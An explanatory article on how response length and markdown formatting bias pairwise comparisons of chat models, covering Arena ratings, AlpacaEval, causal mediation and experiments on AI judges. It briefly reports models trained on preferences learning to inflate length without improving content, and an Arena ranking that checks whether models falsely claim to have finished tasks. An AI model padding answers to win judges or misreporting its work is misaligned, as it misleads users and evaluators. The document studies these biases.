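# Response length and formatting as confounders in pairwise comparisons of chat models

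## How chat models are compared in pairs

A chat model is an AI system that replies to written prompts in conversation. Many prompts, such as requests for advice, an explanation or a draft email, have more than one acceptable answer and no answer key. Researchers and developers therefore often rank chat models by pairwise comparison. A judge sees two models' answers to the same prompt and either picks the better one or calls a tie. Researchers and developers then combine the verdicts from thousands of prompts into a ranking.

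In a hypothetical comparison, someone asks two models whether 2100 will be a leap year. One answers, "No. Century years are leap years only when they divide evenly by 400, and 2100 does not." The other reaches the same conclusion in about 300 words, with three headings, the verdict in bold, a bulleted list of the calendar rules and a closing section on the reform of 1582. Both answers are correct, and the judge prefers the long one. The judge may have found the history useful, in which case the long answer did have better content, or the headings and length may have looked like careful work. The recorded vote is the same in both cases.

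Long and heavily formatted answers tend to win pairwise comparisons, and models trained on the results tend to write longer answers. Verbosity bias is a judge's preference for longer answers beyond what their content warrants. It complicates one of the main uses of pairwise results, which is to show that a new version of a model improves on the old one. If the new version wins 60% of the comparisons and its answers are also 50% longer, readers can't tell from the win rate alone how much of the gain comes from presentation and how much from better content.

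### Human judges and AI judges

The best-known human judges are the visitors to Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. (Older papers call it Chatbot Arena or LMArena; it took its present name in January 2026.) A visitor types any prompt, two models answer it side by side with their names hidden, and the visitor votes. The site then reveals the names and, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), draws new models for the next response. Visitors can also choose two models by name and compare them, but under the rules in Arena's *FAQ* those votes do not count toward the ranking. Hiding the names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote, but visitors can still be influenced by the length and formatting of the responses.

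An AI judge is a language model that a researcher has prompted to choose the better of two responses. Developers use AI judges because they are cheaper than a large public vote, which can't be run for every experimental version of a model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AI judging as a low-cost approximation to Arena. It treats Arena's ranking as a "silver standard" rather than a gold one because internet users may themselves focus more on surface features than on things that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy.

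AlpacaEval, a typical design, uses a fixed set of 805 prompts. The tested model and a baseline model, which was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 version, both answer each prompt. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, reads both answers and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of those probabilities is the tested model's win rate, its expected share of wins against the baseline. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three prompts would give a win rate of 60%. A model compared with itself scores 50% by construction, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 30% into 70%.

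AlpacaEval's designers randomized the order of the two answers but didn't adjust for length, because the human raters in their data also tended to prefer long answers. That was reasonable for a tool meant for in-house development, but it became a problem once AlpacaEval turned into a public leaderboard and people had a reason to raise their scores. Dubois and colleagues found that changing one line of instruction moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 22.9%, when it was told to be concise, to 64.3%, when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

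Two other distortions come up often in this literature. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because it appears first or second. Shuffling the order evens this out over many comparisons. Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to favor its own answers or those of a closely related model.

### From votes to ratings

A win rate depends on the opponent, so 60% against a weak model may be a poorer result than 45% against a strong one. With hundreds of models in the pool, a ranking needs a common scale. Arena gets one from the Bradley-Terry model, a logistic regression that gives every model a single number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

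P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Equivalently, the log-odds of a win for A, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing, equal a − b. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes how Arena fits the strengths by regression. Each battle is one row of data, with 1 in the column of the left-hand model, −1 in the column of the right-hand model, and 0 in all the others. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. The regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

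Arena reports the result on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess, which only requires stretching the numbers:

rating gap = 400 × log-odds / ln 10

On this scale, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. Suppose A beats B in 64% of their battles. The odds are 0.64 / 0.36, or about 1.78, the log-odds are 0.575, and the gap is 100 points. If B is also 100 points above a third model, C, then A is 200 points above C, and the method predicts that A will beat C about 76% of the time, even if no one has compared them directly. The method therefore needs relatively few votes. It also assumes that one number per model is enough. A model that excels at code and fails at poetry still gets a single strength, averaged over whatever visitors asked.

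Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and they are small near the top. On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) posted on November 22, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520. By the formula, Carbon should win about 51% of battles between the two. It should beat the fifteenth-place model, which had 1,493 points, about 55% of the time, and Granite 4.1 8B, a much smaller model with 1,305 points, about 78% of the time. A presentation habit that adds only a few points to a model's score can therefore change the order near the top, unless the calculation adjusts for it.

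A tie counts as half a win. In the 128,287 human votes documented on the Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* page, for instance, a loss is scored as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1. A tie therefore moves the two models' estimated strengths closer together. The rating code in a forum thread titled *Human level representation?*, which appears to date from the site's early days, counts a "both bad" vote as a tie. Under that rule, two excellent answers and two useless ones have the same effect on the ratings, which measure only the models' relative strength, not their absolute quality.

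The reliability of the ratings depends partly on the number of votes behind them. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of how well several rating systems predicted held-back comparisons. Bradley-Terry, which Arena adopted in December 2023, could be accurate, but only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a system from e-sports, gave the most consistent results when the numbers were uneven. Arena's current software partly addresses this problem by reweighting the data to treat models with fewer comparisons fairly.

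Arena also publishes a confidence interval for each rating and a range of plausible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. The intervals account for sampling error from a finite number of votes, but not for preferences that voters share. If most voters favor long answers, more votes will narrow the intervals without removing the effect of that preference on the ratings.

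### Markdown and style features

Chat models write plain text and format it with markdown, a set of simple marks that chat interfaces turn into visual layout. A line that starts with a hash sign appears as a heading, words between double asterisks appear in bold, and lines that start with a hyphen or a number appear as list items. Markdown also has marks for blocks of computer code. Because the marks are ordinary characters, a short program can count them in millions of answers.

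Researchers call such countable surface properties style features. The analysis by Li and colleagues, as first published by LMSYS (2024), the research group in which Arena began, used four of them: the length of the answer and the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. Length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model handles as single items.

A comparison depends on the difference between the two answers, but a raw difference in length would be misleading. Twenty extra tokens are barely noticeable when one answer has 500 tokens and the other 520, but they double an answer of 20. Li and colleagues therefore divide the difference by the combined length of both answers, which gives about 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. If the two leap-year answers had 20 and 380 tokens, the result would be 0.9, close to the maximum of 1.

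These counts are crude because they treat a numbered list of eight steps that a reader has to follow in order the same as eight bullets of padding, and none of the four features measures a confident tone or a compliment to the user. Choosing the features also takes judgment. Li and colleagues call length a possible confounder, roughly a nuisance variable that sways the verdict, and they concede that what counts as one is partly a matter of interpretation. They mention that the same regression could include other features, such as words associated with refusing a request. Style control means adding such features to the Bradley-Terry regression so that it estimates the models' strengths with presentation held equal.

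Li and colleagues considered a contest between two hypothetical models. One is accurate and good at code but terse. The other is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery answers in attractive markdown. If each model gets only a single rating, the two can score the same, and a reader of the leaderboard could not tell them apart.

### How verdicts become training data

Developers also use pairwise verdicts to train models, which is called preference training. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which a model that has only learned to continue text learns to imitate example answers. Judges then compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses the results to train a reward model, a second network that scores individual answers. To train it, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the scores of two answers in place of the strengths of two models.

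In the next step, reinforcement learning, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty that grows as the chat model drifts from its starting point, because a reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those in its training data, and a chat model trained to score well tends to find such answers. Two common algorithms are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO limits how far a single update can move the model and uses an additional network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops the additional network and compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

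Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model's probabilities.

Whichever method a developer uses, the model learns the judges' tastes along with their better reasons for preferring an answer. If the judges tended to prefer long answers, training will reward length itself, and answers may get longer without getting better, which is known as length inflation.

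### Why pairwise results matter in late 2026

Arena has become a large business and a standard reference. Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive and a co-author of the style analysis, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the whole platform, which also covers images, video and code, had more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors in June 2026. The text leaderboard of November 22 used 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), and the only other startup with a crowdsourced comparison site, Yupp, closed in March.

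Arena has started to measure more than general preference. In October 2026 it added an alignment ranking whose criteria include whether models falsely claim to have finished a task, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). But the site is still best known for votes between two anonymous answers, and those votes start to influence models before their release. Developers test unreleased versions on the site under codenames, and Arena says on its *How It Works* page that it shares some of visitors' feedback with developers to help them build better models. It also sells developers detailed analyses of how their models perform. A developer can therefore learn what visitors reward, train the next version to supply it, and cite the higher rating at launch as evidence of progress.

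## What it means for style to explain an improvement

To work out how much of a new version's gain comes from style, an analyst has to estimate how people would have voted if that version had kept its content but matched the old version's length and use of headings, bold text and lists. Nobody cast those votes, so any estimate depends on causal assumptions.

### Length as a mediator

Suppose judges compare an old and a new version of one model. The version affects an answer's content, such as whether the facts are right and the code runs, and also its length. Both can affect the verdict. Content also affects length, because an answer that covers four cases needs more words than one that covers two. The prompt affects content, length and verdict, but not which version answers.

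*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) defines a mediator as a variable on the path from a cause to its outcome. Length is a mediator of the version's effect, since the version determines the length and the length may sway the judge. Confounding arises when the cause and the outcome share a common cause that the analyst hasn't controlled for. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) restricts the term "confounder" to variables that precede the cause or, in a causal diagram, that the cause does not influence. Length can't be a confounder of the version's effect in this strict sense, because an answer has no length until a model writes it.

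Research on chat models uses "confounder" and "mediator" more loosely. Dubois and colleagues call length both in the same paper. *MedArena* (2026), which compares models by clinicians' preferences, includes a "confounder analysis" of length, headers, lists, bold text and citations. The distinction matters because adjusting for a confounder removes an error from the estimated effect, while adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect. Whether to remove that part depends on the research question.

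The confounders here affect the link between length and the verdict. Li and colleagues give the example of visible reasoning. A model that works through a problem step by step writes a longer answer and may also write a better one, so longer answers will win more often even if no voter cares about length. Prompt type can have a similar effect. If the new version has improved mainly at coding, and its coding answers have also grown the most, large differences in length will coincide with wins. A regression that ignores prompt type will then attribute some of the coding gain to length. Voters' aims can also matter. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes how users' unstated objectives influence both the prompts they write and the feedback they give. Someone who wants a thorough briefing may ask a question that draws long answers and then vote for the longer one.

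None of this undermines the comparison between versions as long as the prompt doesn't determine which model answers. AlpacaEval meets that condition by giving every model the same prompts, and Arena meets it by sampling the models itself. But neither assigns lengths at random, so the prompt can still confound estimates of the effect of length.

### Total effect and controlled direct effect

The total effect of a change is the difference it makes when everything downstream is free to respond. The controlled direct effect is the difference it makes when a mediator stays at a set level. With Y for how well an answer does with judges and m for a chosen length, the definitions that Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, sets out become:

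total effect = E[Y(new)] − E[Y(old)]

controlled direct effect at length m = E[Y(new, m)] − E[Y(old, m)]

In Pearl's example, a drug for a disease causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin itself affects the disease. Researchers need the drug's total effect to learn how much it helps people who keep using aspirin as they do now. To decide whether doctors should encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment, they need the drug's direct effect with and without aspirin.

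A company that wants to know which version its users will prefer, at whatever length each version writes, needs the total effect, which the raw win rate estimates. A developer who wants to know whether training improved anything besides verbosity needs the controlled direct effect. So does a customer who plans to limit every answer to 100 words, with m set to 100 words.

The choice of m can matter a great deal. A new version with more knowledge than the old one might win easily at 600 words but only tie at 60, where the answers are too short for the extra knowledge to show. Statisticians call this an interaction. Igelström and colleagues explain that when there is an interaction, the controlled direct effect changes with the level of the mediator, and subtracting it from the total effect no longer gives a meaningful indirect effect. "At equal length" is therefore an incomplete description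 unless the result is the same at every length.

Pearl also defines a natural direct effect, which holds the mediator at the level it would have had without the change. Here, the new version would answer each prompt at the length of the old version's answer. This comes closest to the everyday question of how much of an observed gain is due to style. The effect is very hard to measure in medicine because researchers can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* describes natural effects as not experimentally testable. The problem is less severe with chat models because both versions can answer the same prompt, so the old answer's length is known. It is still difficult to get the new version to write at that length without changing anything else.

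Neither quantity predicts what would happen if a developer capped answer length. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, an epidemiology paper, points out that even if half of an effect runs through an intermediate variable, blocking that variable would not necessarily prevent half of the outcomes. A cap could reduce the new version's lead by more than length's estimated share if it forced the model to leave out something important.

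### Three readings of a length effect

Suppose longer answers win more often, even in comparisons between the same two models. At least three explanations are possible, and all may be partly true.

Length may mislead judges, who may take it as a sign of effort or expertise, or not check whether the additional sentences add any information. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, is consistent with this. Preferred answers were systematically longer than the ones they beat, while models that did better in pairwise comparisons tended to do worse on the safety-critical parts of a grading rubric. This shows that preferred models can be less safe, but not that length caused the preference, since judges may have preferred the winning answers for other reasons.

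Or the extra text may be useful, as the calendar history in the leap-year example may have been. In that case length still causally affects the verdict, but only because the extra words contain something the reader wants.

Length may also indicate unmeasured quality, as with visible reasoning. If correct answers tend to be longer and the regression includes length but not correctness, the coefficient on length reflects some of the value of being correct. In *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of French votes, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) warn for similar reasons that controlling for length can remove a signal of quality along with the bias.

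These explanations lead to different predictions about how editing an answer affects its votes. If length misleads judges, padding will win votes. If the extra text is useful, padding will win few votes, but adding relevant facts will win more and cutting them will lose some. If length only correlates with unmeasured quality, an editor could cut surplus words from a correct answer without losing votes.

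Many analyses assume from the start that style's influence on ratings is spurious. The textbook *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024), for instance, describes the content of an answer as having a direct effect on its rating and the path through style as spurious. This simplification is reasonable for a purely decorative feature, but length is harder to classify. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that length can mediate several mechanisms, so a scheme that labels whole features as either spurious or relevant may label length relevant even when part of its influence is spurious.

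### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate these influences for AI judges. They split the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer, given factors such as correctness, consistency and toxicity. By definition it doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it tends to grow with length. Hu and colleagues measured it as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the text adds beyond what the prompt already implies.

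Hu and colleagues tested the split between desirability and information mass on AlpacaEval, with its usual baseline and judge, GPT-4 Turbo. They first varied desirability while keeping information mass about the same. Pasting the same answer three times added length but no information, and these answers won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, as did biased, illogical and toxic ones. When they instead varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers, the detailed answers did best and the concise ones worst.

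This is good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo was not just counting words. But information mass measures how much information an answer contains, not whether anyone needs it. In an example from Hu and colleagues, someone asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 Turbo preferred an answer of roughly 600 words, while people preferred one of about 200. The longer answer may well have contained more information, but the people didn't seem to want it. An effect of information mass on preferences can therefore come from useful information or from extra material that misleads the judge. The experiments also give only general support for the assumption that quality is the sum of the two parts.

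Hu and colleagues then matched lengths directly. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new baseline answers in five length bands, from 0 to 200 words up to 800 to 1,000 words, and compared each tested answer with a baseline from the same band. With human judges, detailed answers won 61.6% of comparisons with the ordinary baseline and 56.0% with the length-matched one. In log-odds, their lead fell from 0.47 to 0.24, so about half of it remained when lengths were similar. The remaining lead is close to a controlled direct effect, but matching also changed the baseline answers, and a GPT-4 Turbo answer written to a word limit may differ from its ordinary answer in more than length. Hu and colleagues list this among their limitations.

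Hu and colleagues also criticize the length-controlled win rate, a regression estimate of how a model would do at equal length. It was 35.2% for concise answers, but people preferred those answers only 10.8% of the time. They consider the gap a sign that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable. But the two figures should differ, because the human figure is a total effect, which includes whatever the short answers lost by being short, and the length-controlled figure is supposed to leave that out. A fairer test is the human win rate against length-matched baselines, which was 29.6%, much closer to 35.2% though still lower.

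### A worked example

In an invented example, a new version writes answers 50% longer than the old version's and leads it by 0.40 in log-odds, which is a win rate of 59.9%. Li and colleagues' measure, the difference in length divided by the combined length, is 0.2 for these answers. A regression on the votes gives length a coefficient of 1.25, so length contributes 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.25 to the lead:

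0.40 (total) = 0.25 (through length) + 0.15 (at equal length)

A lead of 0.15 corresponds to a win rate of 53.7%. If every effect that occurs through length counts as style, style explains 0.25 of the 0.40 lead, or 62.5%.

If 0.15 of the length term reflects useful information in the longer answers, style accounts for only 0.10, or 25% of the lead. Content accounts for the other 0.30, which alone would give a win rate of 57.4%.

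| Part of the length term that is useful information | Style's share of the lead | Win rate from content alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 53.7% |
| 0.15 | 25% | 57.4% |
| All 0.25 | 0% | 59.9% |

The votes are identical in all three rows, so the voting data can't show whether the release was mostly a change of style or mostly an improvement in content.

Unmeasured quality may also bias the coefficient of 1.25. If an experiment found that the coefficient for length alone was only 0.5, length would contribute 0.10 and style would explain at most 25% of the lead. But if the new version rambles when it doesn't know the answer, many of its longest answers will be among its worst. The regression will then underestimate the appeal of length, and style's share could be higher than 62.5%.

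The share of an improvement that style explains also depends on the scale. Log-odds and percentage points give almost the same share when win rates are near 50%, but not when the lead is large. Suppose a model leads by 3.0 in log-odds and half of that lead comes from length. Removing the length term lowers its win rate from 95.3% to 81.8%, so length explains 50% of the lead in log-odds but only 30% in percentage points above 50%.

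A difference in log-odds can also shrink when probabilities are averaged over a varied population, even without confounding. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives the example of a randomized treatment that multiplies the odds of an outcome by 10 for every kind of patient, but by only about 1.6 in the population as a whole, because the patients are very different from one another. An analyst who fits one regression without length and another with it, and attributes the whole change in the lead to length, will therefore mix mediation with this averaging effect. In the invented example the error would probably be small. If the length term varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.375, the regression without length would estimate the lead at about 0.39 instead of 0.40. The error could be larger with more variation.

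### What votes alone cannot identify

Votes on randomly assigned models can identify the total effect, but to estimate a controlled direct effect from them, an analyst has to assume that the regression includes every important common cause of length and the verdict. The epidemiology critique concludes that the widespread practice of adjusting for intermediate variables to find the mediated share "lacks a reliable foundation", because it is valid only under very restrictive assumptions.

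The data also need enough overlap in answer length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that estimating how length affects a model's win rate requires both long and short answers from that model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether it has them. One model trained in that study wrote answers that were, on average, 1,883 characters longer than those of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If a new version almost never writes a short answer, its win rate at the old version's length is an extrapolation. The paper suggests asking such models for shorter or longer answers.

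Length also combines several treatments. An extra 100 words might be an example, a warning, a repetition or a compliment to the user, and each could affect a judge differently. A regression on length estimates the average effect over the mix the models happened to write. If the next version of a model adds a different kind of text, the old coefficient may not apply.

Even a perfect estimate of the effect of length would not show which row of the table is right, because a vote doesn't record whether the extra words informed the judge or merely impressed them. Lamparth and colleagues similarly conclude that preference data in general can't fully separate spurious features from relevant ones, and that separating them further requires interventions, trusted labels of quality or other strong assumptions.

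An experiment could provide the interventions. Pearl notes that researchers can estimate a controlled direct effect when they randomize both the cause and the mediator. Li and colleagues, who describe their analysis as observational, said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomized trials of length and markdown. An editor could prepare a short and a long form of each answer from two versions of a model, keeping the claims the same in both forms, and judges could see randomly chosen pairs. Comparing the new version's answers with the old version's, with both short or both long, would give the controlled direct effect at each length. Comparing the two forms of a single answer would give the effect of length with the content fixed. Comparisons with a third form, lengthened with facts that experts have marked as correct and relevant, would show how much judges value useful information. If these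 effects together were much smaller than the length effect in ordinary votes, unmeasured quality would be a likely explanation for the difference.

The hardest part is making the rewrites, because a language model that rewrites an answer often changes things it was supposed to leave alone. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) deal with this by rewriting twice. To measure the effect of length, for example, they would have a model shorten a long answer and then lengthen the result, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. If the model always corrects typos, both rewrites will have correct spelling, so the corrections won't affect the comparison.

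Reber and colleagues tested RATE on film reviews, adding typos only to those that began with a vowel. Beginning with a vowel should not affect a reward model's score. RATE correctly estimated an effect near zero, while comparisons that used the original reviews showed a growing penalty as the typos increased. On several widely used reward models, simple averages suggested a much larger effect of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues conclude that apparent length bias in reward models may be mainly an artifact of using simple averages. Their results concern reward models, however, and don't show how people respond to length.

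RATE also assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions. This is plausible for typos but less so for length, since a model may drop a qualification when it shortens an answer or invent an example when it lengthens one. A convincing experiment on length would need someone to check, claim by claim, that the short and long versions have the same content.

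## Experiments on AI judges

AI judges are easier to experiment on than people. A researcher can show a judge the same pair in both orders, edit one answer and ask again, and do this for thousands of pairs at little cost. The experiments differ mainly in how they try to change length or formatting while keeping the content the same.

### Asking for a shorter answer

The easiest way to vary length is to tell a model to be brief or detailed, as the AlpacaEval test of concise and detailed prompts did. The test shows that such an instruction can change a win rate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a model told to be concise may also drop facts, explain less or sound less confident.

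*A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the side effects of twelve style words that researchers commonly use in prompts for chat models, including "concise", "expert" and "friendly". Three models answered opening messages from real and everyday conversations, once with no style instruction and several times with each style word. A small AI judge, Qwen3-8B, then compared each styled answer with the neutral one on all twelve traits. Answers written to be concise won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. The word "efficient" also made answers shorter, but those answers won 37.8% on expertise and 33.8% on helpfulness, so two instructions that both shorten answers can affect the verdict differently.

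If asking a model to be concise makes its answers seem less expert, asking it to be expert as well doesn't easily fix the problem. When Cho and colleagues asked Llama 3 to be both concise and expert, rather than only concise, its win rate on expertise rose from 28.1% to 70.9%. But its win rate on conciseness fell from 81.2% to 48.2%, so its answers were no longer noticeably more concise than the neutral ones.

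These comparisons didn't hold length fixed, so the judge may have rated short answers as less expert simply because they were short, which would itself be verbosity bias. Or the concise answers may have contained less expertise. Instructing a model to be brief can't separate these explanations, so a better experiment would start from a finished answer and edit it.

### Padding a finished answer

The crudest way to lengthen an answer is to repeat it. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo usually rejected answers pasted three times over, which suggests that a capable judge notices repetition. Realistic padding is harder to spot because each sentence looks like it belongs.

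*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) paired 50 short answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, which were supposed to elaborate without adding new facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A parallel set paired markdown and plain-prose versions of the same content.

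| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the five judges rewarded padding. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to penalize it, but its score of −0.12 on 50 pairs is a net difference of only six verdicts, which could easily be chance unless the judge called most of the pairs ties. Llama's score is a net difference of 22 verdicts, which is much less likely to be chance.

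A judge that barely responds to any difference between answers could also score near zero. Soumik therefore added 25 pairs in which a program cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length at a sentence boundary. The longer answer in these pairs is more complete, and all five judges chose it in 88% to 100% of cases. This reveals little about Llama and the two Gemini models, since a judge that merely favored longer answers would also pass. It is more informative about Claude and GPT-4o, which recognized missing content but didn't reward filler. The test is easy, though, because it is usually obvious that an answer is incomplete when more than half its text is missing.

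*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) used the double-rewriting method from RATE, with GPT-4o as the rewriter, to produce a wordy and a more concise version of each answer. The 100 questions came from Arena, and three people judged each pair so that the models' preferences could be compared with the human majority. Pooled together, the study's three AI judges and four reward models chose the wordier answer in 60.1% of cases. The AI judges disagreed with people most over length and vagueness.

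Even this method doesn't guarantee that both answers have the same content. In a sample pair about the benefits of exercise, the short answer mentions heart health, muscles and stress. The wordy one also gives jogging and cycling as examples, recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. Someone could reasonably prefer it for those details. This is why the human votes matter. They show when a judge values the extra words more than readers do, although they don't show that those words were worthless.

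Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested whether length can overturn a real difference in quality. They started with pairs in which people had already picked the better answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash then removed surplus length from the better answer and added some to the worse one, with instructions to change as little else as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the edited pairs, and the researchers discarded any in which its choice differed from the original human preference, which left 291 of 500 pairs for length. Sensitivity to length, the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the edit, was 66.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and about 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

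The sensitivity measure counts only flips from right to wrong, and verdicts can also change arbitrarily. Across all twelve biases that Zhou and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5-Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, a net loss of 21.5 percentage points in accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's counts were 384 and 291, a net loss of only 2.1 points. Claude's net loss is too large to be chance, but most of its apparent sensitivity may be ordinary instability on rewritten text. The filter could also make judges look more robust than they are. It removed any pair on which added length led Gemini 2.5 Pro to the wrong verdict, so at least one strong judge had already judged each remaining pair correctly despite the edit.

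### Enforcing a length budget

Researchers can require every model to write to the same length instead of editing answers afterward. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four models summarized each article, and four AI judges compared the summaries in pairs.

Each summary had a target of 10% of the article's length, with a tolerance of 10% either way, so an 800-word article needed a summary of 72 to 88 words. GPT-OSS-120b hit this range on the first draft 60% of the time, and GLM-4.5-Air only 7% of the time. When a draft missed, a program gave the model the word count, the target and the difference, and the model tried again. After five failures, the program started a new conversation and asked for 80% of the target length. At later restarts it asked for 60%.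 It still checked each draft against the true target. The program stopped after 100 attempts and kept the closest draft, which happened for 4 of 800 summaries.

The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs with the first drafts and 57% with the budget in force, a drop in log-odds from 1.05 to 0.28. Winners were on average 13 to 14 words longer than losers in the first drafts, and about one word longer under the budget.

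Verbosity bias can't account for the whole drop, because most first drafts that missed the target were too short. GLM-4.5-Air's median draft had only 23% of the target word count, and Kimi-K2's had 77%. A summary at a quarter of the intended length probably leaves out a good deal that matters, and judges were right to mark it down. The loop then gave models with short drafts a number of words they could add to cover more important details. This changed content and length together, and Zarei and colleagues themselves describe the loop as guaranteeing length but not meaning. The remaining 57% is also hard to interpret, because summaries of the same article could still differ by up to a fifth of the target length. Some verbosity bias may have survived, or the better summarizers may have used more of their allowance.

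When the summaries matched in length, their order had a large influence on the judges' choices. Zarei and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and required a winner each time. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same slot both times, and therefore a different summary, in as few as 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in up to 53%. The judges usually favored the slot next to the article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek picked the first slot in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second for 1%. When the article came after them, it picked the first slot in both orders for 7% and the second for 26%.

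The likely explanation is that equal length removed an easy basis for choosing. The summaries were close paraphrases of one another, so judges that had to name a winner chose by position. The evidence for this is mixed. Pairs on which judges flipped were barely more similar in wording than pairs on which they were consistent, so similarity doesn't predict when judges will choose by position. But when judges could answer "equal", the pairs they called equal in both orders were more similar than the pairs for which they picked a winner, which suggests that judges can sometimes detect when two summaries differ little.

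This also helps to explain why Soumik found almost no position bias. Those judges could call a tie between two identical answers, which are easier to recognize as equal than near-equivalent summaries are. When Zarei and colleagues asked judges for an overall preference between summaries, adding an "equal" option alone made the judges less consistent in six of eight settings. It worked better to have judges first write an analysis of each summary against four criteria, then compare the summaries on each criterion with "equal" available. This cut inconsistency between the two orders by 44% to 65% compared with the same procedure without the analysis or the "equal" option.

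With both steps in place, judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of criterion-level comparisons, and in about half to two thirds they called a tie both times. A forced choice would have recorded a winner in every comparison. This matters when comparing two versions of a model whose answers are about equally long, because some of the verdicts will reflect the prompt layout more than any difference between the versions. Showing each pair in both orders doesn't enable a judge to detect differences in quality that it would otherwise miss. Consistent verdicts can also be wrong, and the experiment had no human verdicts to check them against.

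### Comparing judges with people

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compares AI judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of ordinary, unedited model answers in seven languages. Trained annotators and twelve AI judges chose the better answer or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The paper measures length bias as how much more often a judge favored the longer answer than the annotators did on the same pairs, counting a tie as half.

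If longer answers tend to be better, people should prefer them too, so subtracting the rate at which people prefer longer answers removes some of the preference that quality justifies. It also removes any verbosity bias that judges share with people. A judge with a score of zero favors longer answers no more than the annotators do, but it may share their bias.

On average, the judges favored the longer answer 64.9% of the time and the human annotators 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges exceeded the human rate, including GPT-4o-mini by 11.3 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4 by 6.6, GPT-5 by 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.8. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, were about two points below it. They are weak evidence that a judge can be less drawn to length than people are, because they failed to return a usable verdict in roughly 27% and 37% of cases, and the comparison includes only pairs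 for which a judge gave valid verdicts in both orders.

For overall quality, AI judges and people favored the longer answer equally often when the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges favored it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. When the annotator called a tie but the judge named a winner, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

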